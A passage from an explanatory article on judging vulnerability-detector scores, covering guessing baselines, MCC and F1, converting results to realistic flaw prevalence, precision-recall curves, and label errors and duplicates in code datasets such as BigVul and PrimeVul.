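p × 2pq / (p + q) + (1 − p) × 2(1 − p)(1 − q) / (2 − p − q)

When less than about 17% of the items are vulnerable, the guessing score is highest at q = 0, so the majority-answer formula given earlier is the right baseline. At higher prevalence, a mixture of answers scores higher. For example, on a balanced test set a coin flip scores 0.50, while either constant answer scores 0.33.

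The fair comparison is with whichever guessing strategy scores highest. Van de Bijl and colleagues compare a baseline to a high-jump bar, which reveals nothing about an athlete if anyone can clear it. A coin flip is very easy to beat on a test set where 95% of the answers are the same.

### The best of many tries

These baselines all assume a single guess. Testers often try many prompts and report the one that worked best, which makes a high score by luck more likely. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers.

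For accuracy, the expected best score among t guessers can be calculated from F(k), the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right. The probability that all t guessers get at most k right is F(k) raised to the power t, which gives the distribution of the best score and therefore its average. On 100 two-way questions, one guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%.

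Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks with six small language models, which they had compressed to make the tasks harder. The best prompt beat the usual random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did no better than the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. This stronger baseline is unnecessary if the tester chooses the prompt on one set of questions and reports its score on a separate set.

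They derived the method for accuracy, but the same logic applies to F1, where luck can matter more because the score depends heavily on a small number of flaws. If ten programs each flag a random half of the invented test set, each finds 25 of the 50 flaws on average, for an F1 of 0.091. The luckiest of the ten finds about 30 and scores about 0.11, higher than flagging everything would. Detector A also found 30, but with 100 reports instead of 500. A random 100 functions would contain about five flaws, so luck with prompts cannot plausibly explain its result.

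### Scores with a fixed chance level

Under some measures, random guessing has the same expected score whatever the class sizes and however many items it flags, setting aside rules that give every item the same answer. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) calls this property a constant baseline. Accuracy and F1 do not have it, and neither does F1 averaged over the classes.

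A program that flags a share q at random has an expected recall of q, and its expected false alarm rate is also q. Any score built on the difference between these two rates therefore has a fixed chance level. Three are common:

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of safe items that the detector leaves alone: (recall + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2. Guessing scores 0.5.
- **Recall minus false alarm rate** is the score that the OWASP Benchmark, a public test suite for security scanners, uses to compare tools. It is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Statisticians know it as Youden's index or informedness. Guessing scores 0.
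- **The Matthews correlation coefficient**, or MCC, is the correlation between the verdicts and the correct answers: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)). It ranges from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0.

| Score | Guessing | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.763 | 0.597 |
| Recall minus false alarm rate | 0 | 0.526 | 0.195 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.382 | 0.349 |

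All three scores make it clear that both detectors have some skill, which is not clear from an F1 of 0.40 or 0.31 alone. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC because F1 and accuracy can look far too good on imbalanced data. In an extreme example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a classifier finds 90 of 100 positive items but also flags all 10 negative ones. Its F1 is 0.90, but its MCC is −0.10, slightly worse than guessing. Comparing F1 with its baseline would also have revealed the problem, since flagging every item in that test scores 0.95.

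Balanced accuracy and the OWASP score have a fixed chance level, but they ignore prevalence, so they can be high even when nearly every report is wrong. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Its balanced accuracy is always 0.85, but its precision falls from 0.889 when half of the items are positive to 0.008 when one in 1,000 is. Its MCC falls from 0.704 to 0.074 over the same range. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer MCC to both balanced accuracy and the OWASP score. But scores that ignore prevalence are easier to compare between test sets with different proportions of positive items, whereas an MCC of 0.40 on one set may reflect more skill than 0.60 on another.

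MCC has critics too. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out that part of the formula depends on how lopsided a system's verdicts are. MCC equals recall minus the false alarm rate, multiplied by

√(vulnerable items × safe items / (reported items × unreported items))

For Detector A this factor is 0.73, and for Detector B, which reports only 15 functions, it is 1.79. B's MCC is therefore almost as high as A's, even though B's lead over guessing on the OWASP score is well under half of A's. Rewarding B for cautious reporting may be sensible if false alarms do a lot of harm, but the formula doesn't take that harm into account. MCC is also undefined for a program that never reports anything, which is the most important baseline for weighted F1.

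Its reputation as a balanced measure is also poorly supported. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) traced the phrase "generally regarded as a balanced measure" to Wikipedia and attributed the claim to three anonymous editors, not to evidence.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* favours expected cost, which requires the user to assign a cost to each kind of mistake. If missing a flaw is as bad as k false alarms, Detector A's mistakes cost 70 + 20k and Detector B's cost 5 + 40k, so A is better when k is above 3.25. Ranking by F1 can give a very different result from ranking by cost. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting a classifier's cutoff in an artificial test where a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The cutoff chosen to maximise F1 had the best F1 but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 cases, compared with 274 for the lowest-cost cutoff.

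Changing the score does not always change which model wins. Gösgens and colleagues compared versions of a rain forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked the versions differently in 96.5% of comparisons, but F1 and MCC did so in only 3.4%. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) treats a constant baseline as a property that may help interpretation but does not come from the problem a user wants to solve. A reader can use MCC or balanced accuracy to check whether a detector beats guessing, and still judge it by the mistakes that matter to its users.

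### Language models against chance

Early tests of language models often produced scores close to chance. *From Large to Mammoth* (Lin and Mohaisen, 2025) describes a study by Steenhoek and colleagues in which eleven models, including GPT-4, judged single functions. The models' balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.63, and they failed to tell a flawed function from its repaired version 76% of the time. If success required a correct verdict on both versions, flipping a coin for each would fail 75% of the time.

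Lin and Mohaisen ran their own tests of models such as LLaMA-2, Gemma and GPT-4 on whole files, using 140 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Java files and a smaller set in C and C++. They found that some models identified vulnerabilities well, while some configurations were no better than guessing. All of these models are now several generations old.

Newer models do much better on at least one related task. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Ertan and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models two versions of the same function, from before and after a security fix, and asked each model to choose one. The order was random, so guessing scores 0.5. Each model saw 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java.

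When the prompt didn't mention security, GLM-5 chose the repaired version in 87.8% of the C and C++ pairs, GPT-5.4 in 86.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 86.4%. The older LLaMA 3 70B chose it in 71.9%, and Mistral Large 2512 in 48.0%, about what guessing would score. Asking explicitly for the more secure version raised the average from 75.6% to 77.7%, and the best score, from Kimi K2.5, was 89.0%.

The leading models are far above chance, but choosing between two versions is easier than detection because the model only has to compare them. Many repairs add a check, so labeling the longer version as the repaired one might be enough to beat 0.5. A detector is usually given one function with nothing to compare it to, and it also needs a threshold for reporting a flaw. A model could choose correctly in nearly every pair and still flag both versions when given them separately, which would produce a false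 alarm for every flaw it found.

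## Converting a score to the conditions of real code

In many test sets, half of the functions are vulnerable. Flaws are far rarer in real software, so a detector with the same recall and false alarm rate as in the test will raise many more false alarms for every flaw it finds. A reader can estimate how many from those two rates and how common flaws are in the code the detector will check.

### Precision at a new prevalence

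Let t be recall, f the false alarm rate and p the prevalence. A collection of N functions contains pN flaws, and the detector reports tpN of them. It also reports f(1 − p)N of the safe functions. Dividing the correct reports by all reports removes N:

Precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Putting this into the formula for vulnerable-class F1 gives

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f(1 − p)/p)

*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on steering language models, uses an equivalent expression to calculate F1 at any chosen prevalence p. Only the term (1 − p)/p, the number of safe functions for each vulnerable one, changes with the collection. It is 1 on a balanced set, 19 at 5% prevalence and 99 at 1%.

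Suppose Detector C, like the classifier in Baygin and colleagues' example, finds 80% of flaws and flags 10% of safe functions. The last row of the table is for the program that never reports anything.

| Prevalence | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.296 | 0.075 | 0.016 |
| False alarms per flaw found | 0.1 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 62.4 |
| Vulnerable-class F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
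| Safe-class F1 | 0.857 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| Weighted F1, silent program | 0.333 | 0.926 | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Nobody knows exactly which column is closest to real code. Guo and colleagues suggest that about one in 500 C functions written by experienced developers is vulnerable. The dataset in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) covers whole codebases from ten projects, and its test portion has 1,110 known vulnerable functions among more than 914,000, or about one in 820. These counts omit undiscovered flaws, but they also combine flaws fixed over several years, so it makes sense to try more than one value of p.

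A lower F1 at a lower prevalence does not mean that the detector has become worse, because the score from guessing falls too. The best guessing strategy is to flag everything, which scores 2p/(1 + p) at prevalence p. Detector C's 0.84 on a balanced set is only about a quarter higher than that score, while its 0.14 at 1% prevalence is seven times as high.

Papers often leave out the false alarm rate, but a reader can recover it from the published precision and recall and the prevalence in the test set:

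f = pt(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − p))

A company that publishes only an F1 from a balanced test set reveals very little about how its detector would do on real code. An F1 of 0.84 on such a set could come from Detector C, from a detector that finds 90% of flaws and flags 24% of safe functions, or from one that finds 73% and flags 0.4%. At 1% prevalence, their F1 scores are 0.14, 0.07 and 0.69.

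### Why weighted F1 goes up

When prevalence drops from 50% in the balanced set to 1%, Detector C's vulnerable-class F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.14, while its weighted F1 rises from 0.85 to 0.94. The detector's error rates on vulnerable and safe functions stay the same. Vulnerable-class F1 falls because the detector still flags 10% of safe functions, and there are now so many safe functions that these false alarms far outnumber the correct reports.

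Weighted F1 rises for two reasons. The safe class's weight grows from 50% to 99%, so the sharp fall in the vulnerable class's F1 has little effect. The safe class's own F1 also improves, because there are fewer flaws to miss and so fewer wrong "safe" verdicts. As flaws become very rare, weighted F1 approaches 2(1 − f)/(2 − f), which does not depend on recall. For Detector C the limit is 0.947, and it would be the same if the detector found none of the flaws.

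The silent program's weighted F1 rises even faster. Detector C scores far higher than the silent program on the balanced set, but by 5% prevalence it scores slightly lower.

A change in prevalence can also reverse a ranking by vulnerable-class F1. Detector A finds 60% of flaws with a false alarm rate of 7.4%, and Detector B finds 20% with a rate of 0.5%.

| Prevalence | 50% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
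| Detector A's F1 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Detector B's F1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a prevalence of about 2.8%, so a headline that A "beats" B could be correct for the test set but wrong for the software its readers want to protect.

### False alarms and reviewer time

At 1% prevalence, 1,000 functions contain 10 flaws. Detector C reports eight of them, along with 99 safe functions. Assuming a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each report, the 107 reports take almost 27 hours, including nearly 25 hours on false alarms. That is more than three hours of review for each real flaw found, compared with 17 minutes on a balanced set.

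Three hours might be worthwhile for a serious flaw in a web browser, but the total reading time grows with the codebase. Chakraborty and colleagues count 153,057 functions in the open-source browser Chromium. Detector C would raise about 15,000 false alarms there, and one person would need roughly two years to read them.

This problem has a longer history in intrusion detection, where software watches a computer system for signs of attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, not the share of attacks detected, limits how well such a system can perform. The base-rate fallacy is judging what an alarm means without considering how rare the event is. In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, 1% of traffic is an attack and the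 system is right 90% of the time on both attacks and normal traffic, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

Detector C shows why the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. At 1% prevalence, increasing its recall from 80% to 100% would raise its F1 only from 0.14 to 0.17, while halving its false alarm rate would raise it to 0.24. For half of its reports to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%, or to 0.16% at a prevalence of 0.2%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a later version of the same argument, warned that the necessary rate may sometimes be unattainable.

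A second check, such as another model or an attempt to trigger the flaw, can greatly improve precision. If it rejected 95% of Detector C's false alarms and kept every real flaw, precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 0.07 to 0.62.

### Curves and the areas under them

Some detectors give each function a score instead of a verdict, so users can choose the cutoff above which a function is reported. A stricter cutoff produces fewer reports. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

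The ROC curve does not depend on prevalence, because recall and the false alarm rate are each calculated from only one class. Precision does depend on it, because it is calculated from both. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* by removing a random half of the positive items from a test. Recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, but precision falls.

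Davis and Goadrich (2006) described how ROC and precision-recall curves are related. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) cites them for the point that one ROC curve corresponds to a different precision-recall curve at each prevalence. Two measured points can be joined with a straight line on an ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot, for which Davis and Goadrich also gave the correct method.

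Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*) argue that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare, because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of negative items that a classifier does not flag. Detector C's specificity of 90% sounds reassuring and places it near the top left corner of an ROC plot, where good detectors appear. A precision-recall plot would clearly show that its precision is only 0.075 at 1% prevalence.

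Boyd and colleagues discovered that precision-recall plots can mislead because the lowest possible precision at a given recall depends on prevalence, the share of functions that are vulnerable. A detector with recall t does worst when it flags every safe function, so at prevalence p its precision is at least pt/(pt + 1 − p). On a balanced set, a detector with 80% recall therefore has a precision of at least 0.44 and an F1 of at least 0.57. At 1% prevalence and the same recall, the minimum F1 is 0.016.

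The area under the curve has a minimum too:

Minimum area = 1 + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) / p

The minimum score comes from the worst possible ranking, which places every safe function above every vulnerable one. It is 0.005 at 1% prevalence and 0.31 on a balanced set, so discarding safe functions until the classes are equal raises the minimum by about 0.3 without any change to the detector. Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling so that a perfect ranking still scores 1. The worst ranking would then score 0 on every test set, but a random ranking would still score about 0.28 on a balanced set and 0.005 at 1% prevalence.

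Flach and Kull's precision-recall-gain curves, proposed in 2015, rescale both axes by prevalence. Siblini and colleagues give the formulas:

Precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

Recall gain = (recall − p) / ((1 − p) × recall)

Linear interpolation between points is valid on this plot, and the baselines are the same for every test set. Substituting the conversion formula simplifies precision gain to 1 − f/t, which does not depend on prevalence. Detector C's precision gain is therefore 0.875 at any prevalence, even when 12 of every 13 reports are false alarms. Its recall gain rises from 0.75 on a balanced set to 0.997 at 1% prevalence. Siblini and colleagues object that the area under this curve is hardly usable when positives are extremely rare, because both gains are mostly close to 1.

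Their own proposal, calibrated precision, calculates what precision would be at a reference prevalence p₀:

Calibrated precision = TP / (TP + FP × p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p)))

The conversion formula can also be applied to counts. If Detector C finds 400 flaws and raises 50 false alarms on a balanced set of 1,000, converting to 1% prevalence multiplies the false alarms by 99, and precision becomes 400 / 5,350, or 0.075. Siblini and colleagues tested their calibration on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. Its results closely matched those of a slower method, which discarded random items until the classes had the desired ratio and averaged the results of 1,000 repetitions.

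They also warn that the choice of p₀ can change which model wins. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, calibrating to 50% produced rankings closer to the ROC AUC rankings than to the uncalibrated ones. Someone comparing detectors for real code should therefore calibrate to a realistic prevalence rather than 50%.

### A dissent about precision-recall areas

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that, contrary to common belief, the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally the better score when positives are rare. It proves that this area and the ROC area weight false alarms differently. Both can be calculated by using the score of each vulnerable item in turn as the cutoff. The ROC area is 1 minus the average false alarm rate at those cutoffs. For the precision-recall area, each false alarm rate is first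 divided by the share of all items reported at that cutoff, and the average is multiplied by 1 − p, the share of items that are not vulnerable, before being subtracted from 1. A false alarm near the top of the ranking therefore lowers the precision-recall area much more than one further down, because the detector has reported few other items at that point.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 functions, one of which is flawed. Moving the flawed function from second place to first raises the precision at its rank from 0.5 to 1.0, while moving it from 200th to 199th raises that precision by 0.00003. Either move adds 0.001 to the ROC area. Which score is better depends on whether the user cares more about the top of the list, not on prevalence.

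They therefore recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them, and when a miss is very harmful, as in early cancer screening. They accept the precision-recall area when false alarms are worse than misses and fairness between groups does not matter, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, improving the precision-recall area favours groups in which positives are common. By the same reasoning, a company that tuned a detector to raise this area might improve it mainly on the programming languages with the most flaws in the test, or on the most common types of flaw.

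McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim they reject. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequently miscited paper appears to be by Davis and Goadrich, who argue that the precision-recall curve can be more informative under imbalance but never recommend the area under it.

Their proof is convincing, but code review often fits the exception they allow. A small team reads from the top of a list until its time runs out, so false alarms at the top do the most harm. A team that guards a critical system and must not miss anything has more reason to use the ROC area. Buyers usually want to know how many of a detector's reports will be right at the cutoff it uses, and neither area measures that. Many language models in these tests give only a yes or a no, which produces a single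 point instead of a curve. The conversion formula still works for that point.

### The trade-off inside F1

Vulnerable-class F1 implies a price for each extra flaw, measured in false alarms. Suppose a detector finds one more flaw and raises k more false alarms. The numerator of the F1 formula, 2TP, grows by 2, and the denominator, which equals the number of reports plus the number of flaws, grows by 1 + k. The score stays the same if 2/(1 + k) equals the current F1, so

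k = 2/F1 − 1

For Detector A, which has an F1 of 0.40, finding one more flaw offsets four more false alarms in the score. The number is 5.5 for Detector B, and for Detector C it is 1.4 on a balanced test set and 13.6 at 1% prevalence. It depends on the detector's F1 and the share of flawed code in the test set, not on how much a missed flaw would harm the user.

Van Rijsbergen's weight β can make recall count for more. The general formula, known as F-beta, is

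Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

DeepsecBench, a test in which models search whole codebases, uses F2, which favours recall. A β above 1 makes a missed flaw equivalent to more false alarms, but how many still depends on the detector's score. Finding one more flaw offsets (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1 additional false alarms, so with β = 2 it offsets 9 for Detector A and about 20 for Detector B.

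Hand and Christen made a related criticism in 2018, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*. Record linkage means matching entries in different databases that refer to the same person. They showed that F1 is also an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = flaws / (flaws + reports)

The weight on recall depends on how many reports the detector makes. It is 50/150, or 0.33, for Detector A and 50/65, or 0.77, for Detector B. Hand and Christen object that the relative importance of recall and precision should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method under evaluation. Here the choice of weights changes which detector wins. B would win by 0.51 to 0.40 if both detectors had A's weights, but A would win by 0.53 to 0.31 if both had B's. The weights also change with prevalence. Detector C's weight on recall drops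 from 0.53 on a balanced set to 0.09 at 1% prevalence.

These changing weights appear only because Hand and Christen rewrote a harmonic mean as an ordinary one. In its original form, F1 gives precision and recall equal weight for every detector. But with either formula, the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the F1 gain from finding one more vulnerability varies between detectors.

The critics offer another answer, a measure called F* that needs no weights. But F* ranks detectors in the same order as F1, so it makes the same trade-offs between misses and false alarms.

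The alternative is to state how many false alarms a miss counts as and keep that number fixed, as expected cost does. At 5% prevalence, Detector A is better than Detector B if a miss is worse than 3.25 false alarms. At 1%, a miss has to be worse than about 17, because A's larger number of false alarms counts for more. A security team can decide whether a miss is that bad, but it can't make that decision from two F1 scores.

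### When the rates change

The conversion assumes that recall and the false alarm rate stay the same on new code, which holds if only the proportions of vulnerable and safe functions change. Real code usually differs from a test set in other ways too, and these differences can change both rates. Experiments with both balanced and imbalanced data show how large the effect can be.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on functions in seven programming languages. The balanced test had 2,026 functions, and the safe ones were repaired versions of vulnerable ones. The imbalanced test had 6,051 functions, of which 16.8% were vulnerable, and the safe ones came instead from code with no security-relevant changes in its history. The values in the "converted" column below come from applying the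 formula to the rates from the balanced test.

| | F1, balanced | F1, converted | F1, measured | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tuned, with examples | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.67 → 0.41 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| UniXcoder | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.89 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 0.12 |
| CodeT5P | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.29 | 0.75 → 0.03 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

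UniXcoder and CodeT5P are small models that Shu and colleagues trained for the task. GPT-4o is a general model from OpenAI, now several generations old. Every F1 fell on the imbalanced test, as the formula predicts, but GPT-4o's weighted F1, calculated from the same results, rose from 0.72 to 0.80. The formula also predicts a much higher F1 for GPT-4o than for UniXcoder on this test, but UniXcoder scored higher.

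The formula failed because the rates had changed. Shu and colleagues also built an imbalanced training set, with about five safe functions for each vulnerable one, so the trained models probably learned to report flaws less often. The new safe functions may also have been easier to recognise than repaired versions of flawed code. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they prompted without further training or examples, found 62% of the flaws in both tests, but its false alarm rate fell from 65% to 50%.

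Other changes are harder to explain. Code Llama, also without training or examples, flagged 92% of the vulnerable functions in the balanced test and 4% in the imbalanced one. A model that judges one function at a time has no information about how common flaws are in the rest of the test, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

Guo and colleagues trained and tested models separately on each of their nine datasets, so they never scored one trained model at two prevalences. But their results show that rare flaws need not mean a low F1. CodeBERT, another small model trained on code, scored 0.59 on the FFmpeg set in which about half of the functions are vulnerable, with a false alarm rate of 49%. At the 3.7% prevalence of their other FFmpeg set, the formula gives an F1 of 0.09 for the same detection and false alarm rates. The version of CodeBERT trained on that second set scored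 0.52, because its false alarm rate was only 0.12%. On the video player VLC, where 0.7% of functions are vulnerable, CodeBERT scored 0.92, but the test portion seems to have had just seven flaws, and one more miss would have lowered the score to 0.83.

Chakraborty and colleagues found much larger drops when they ran earlier detectors on entire codebases. LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, had 96% precision, 84% recall and an F1 of 90% on its original data. On whole codebases its recall rose to 90%, but its precision fell to 1% and its F1 to 2%. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), which did not scan entire codebases, had already found low precision and recall on code from Chromium and Debian for methods with published accuracies of up to 95%.

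The rarity of flaws explains only part of that fall. LineVul's original accuracy, precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. At the new prevalence, that rate would have given a precision of roughly 10% and an F1 of 18%. The rest of the fall came from a rise in the false alarm rate to more than 10%. Chakraborty and colleagues examined false alarms by hand and found that models were reacting to particular words in the code. Some of the "false" alarms may have been real flaws that nobody had reported, which is why the researchers call the remaining functions "uncertain" rather than safe.

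They also retrained LineVul on equal numbers of vulnerable and uncertain functions from the new collection. On whole codebases, the retrained model had a recall of 99% and an F1 of 20%. On LineVul's original test data, its recall was only 69%, and the published figures imply that its false alarm rate was about ten times as high. Its F1 still rose to 75% because vulnerable functions were much more common in that data.

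These figures need some caution. Chakraborty and colleagues give LineVul an ROC area of 58% on whole codebases before retraining. But 90% recall with a false alarm rate near 11% implies an area of at least 80%, so either the area or the other two figures are wrong. The newer PrimeVul collection has cleaner labels as well as rarer flaws, so a lower score on it can't be attributed to lower prevalence alone either.

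Even if the rates stay the same, a small test may not measure the false alarm rate precisely enough. Suppose a detector finds 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms on 100 safe functions. Its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, so at 1% prevalence its precision could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. Running the detector on ordinary code and having people check a random sample of its reports is safer, because this measures precision directly and doesn't require knowing how many flaws the code contains.

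## Checking labelled collections of functions

Every score discussed so far depends on the labels in the test set being correct. In most collections of functions, a script inferred the labels from records of past repairs, without anyone reading the code to assign them. Audits have found that many of these labels are wrong.

### Labels taken from repairs

A commit is a recorded change to a codebase. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe how the makers of BigVul, ReVeal, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, four widely used collections, labelled their functions:

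1. Collect commits that fix security flaws, using sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. Label every function that a commit changed as vulnerable, in its version from before the change.
3. Label the repaired versions, and the functions that the commit left alone, as safe.

Researchers then usually divide the functions at random into training data and test data.

The second step causes the most errors, because a commit that fixes a flaw often changes other functions too. Fixing a buffer overflow, for instance, may require a new parameter for the buffer's size, which means changing every function that calls the repaired one. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, DiverseVul and a collection called Devign. They judged 146 of the labels wrong. In 71 cases, the function had changed only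 to fit a repair elsewhere. In 34, the edit was unrelated, such as a new comment. In the other 41, the commit had not fixed a vulnerability at all. Most of those 41 came from Devign, whose makers had searched commit messages for security keywords.

Ding and colleagues had three people examine 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several collections and vote on whether each label was correct. The three judged 24% of the labels correct in Devign and 94% in SVEN, a small collection that experts had labelled by hand. For BigVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, Ding and colleagues quote an earlier audit, which found 25%, 52% and 60% of the labels correct.

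Auditors disagree about what makes a label correct. Croft and colleagues found 80% of Devign's labels correct, while Risse and colleagues found 47%. Croft and colleagues accepted a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable function, but Ding and colleagues accepted it only if it was a security risk by itself. A label accuracy figure therefore means little unless the paper also defines a correct label.

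The "safe" labels have had much less scrutiny, and both of these audits measured accuracy only for functions labelled vulnerable. A safe label usually means nobody had reported a flaw in that function, and a repaired version may still contain flaws other than the one the commit fixed. If a model finds an unreported flaw in a function labelled safe, the finding counts as a false alarm.

### What a single function can show

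DiverseVul includes a function from the machine learning library TensorFlow that divides by a number its caller supplies. If the number is zero, the program crashes. The callers might all check the number first, but the test set does not include them, so it does not show whether the crash can happen.

Risse and colleagues found that all 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample were vulnerable because of information outside the function, most often another function or the arguments a caller passes. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, they were also able to invent surrounding code that would make the function vulnerable. They concluded that asking whether an isolated function is vulnerable is not a sound way to evaluate detectors.

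That conclusion holds if the label must follow with certainty from the code. But a reviewer who sees an unchecked division can reasonably say that a flaw is likely, and a test can measure whether such judgements are better than guessing. More seriously, models can score well without making such judgements. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function, which took half an hour on a laptop. The table also gives the vulnerable-class F1 for flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each collection.

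| Collection | Flag everything | Word counts only | Best published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

On BigVul, a detector can reach an F1 of 0.86 without any knowledge of how the code works. Scores on Devign look respectable only because nearly half of its functions are labelled vulnerable, and even the best published model barely outscores flagging every function. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost useless, so they can't explain the published F1 of 0.48. Risse and colleagues call such accidental cues the only plausible explanation for the high scores in this field, but acknowledge that they did not prove the published models use them.

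### Copies and dates

If a function appears in both the training data and the test data, a model can classify it correctly from memory. Ding and colleagues removed spaces and line breaks, then looked for each collection's vulnerable test functions in its training data. The share with a copy there was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul had already removed duplicates, but its method treated two copies with different spacing as different functions.

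In the invented test set, a leak of 18.9% would affect about nine of the 50 flaws. If Detector A had memorised all nine, it would have found only 21 of the other 41. Without the nine copies, its F1 would be 0.32 instead of 0.40.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, looked for duplicates within and between seven collections. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions were duplicates. They removed 94% of BigVul's pairs because the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were identical, but most of these are probably functions that a commit left unchanged and that BigVul labels safe. Overlap between collections is a bigger concern for anyone who trains a model on one and tests it on another. About 70% of PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues built, also appears in DiverseVul.

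Random division also lets a model train on later code and be tested on earlier code. It may have trained on the repaired version of a function before being tested on the vulnerable one, or on half of a commit that fixed the same mistake in several places. A recent experiment gives an idea of how much the order matters. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of the language model GLM-5.3-Flash as it processed PrimeVul functions. The classifier's accuracy was 66.2% on held-out parts of the older data and 60.0% on the newest functions. Lbath and Amini kept functions from the same commit together in both tests, so they think the drop probably reflects changes in the code over time.

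### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul to avoid these errors. They merged four existing collections, removed copies, and labelled a function as vulnerable only if a security commit changed it and no other function, or if the National Vulnerability Database entry named either the function or a file in which no other function had changed. In samples of 50, 86% of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92% from the second. The finished collection has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing.

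These rules favour flaws that developers could fix in one place, so PrimeVul probably contains too few of the flaws that span several functions.

Ding and colleagues then trained five models on BigVul, tested them on both collections, and trained them again on PrimeVul. The scores are F1 for the vulnerable class.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
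|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| UniXcoder | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| CodeT5 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CodeBERT | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

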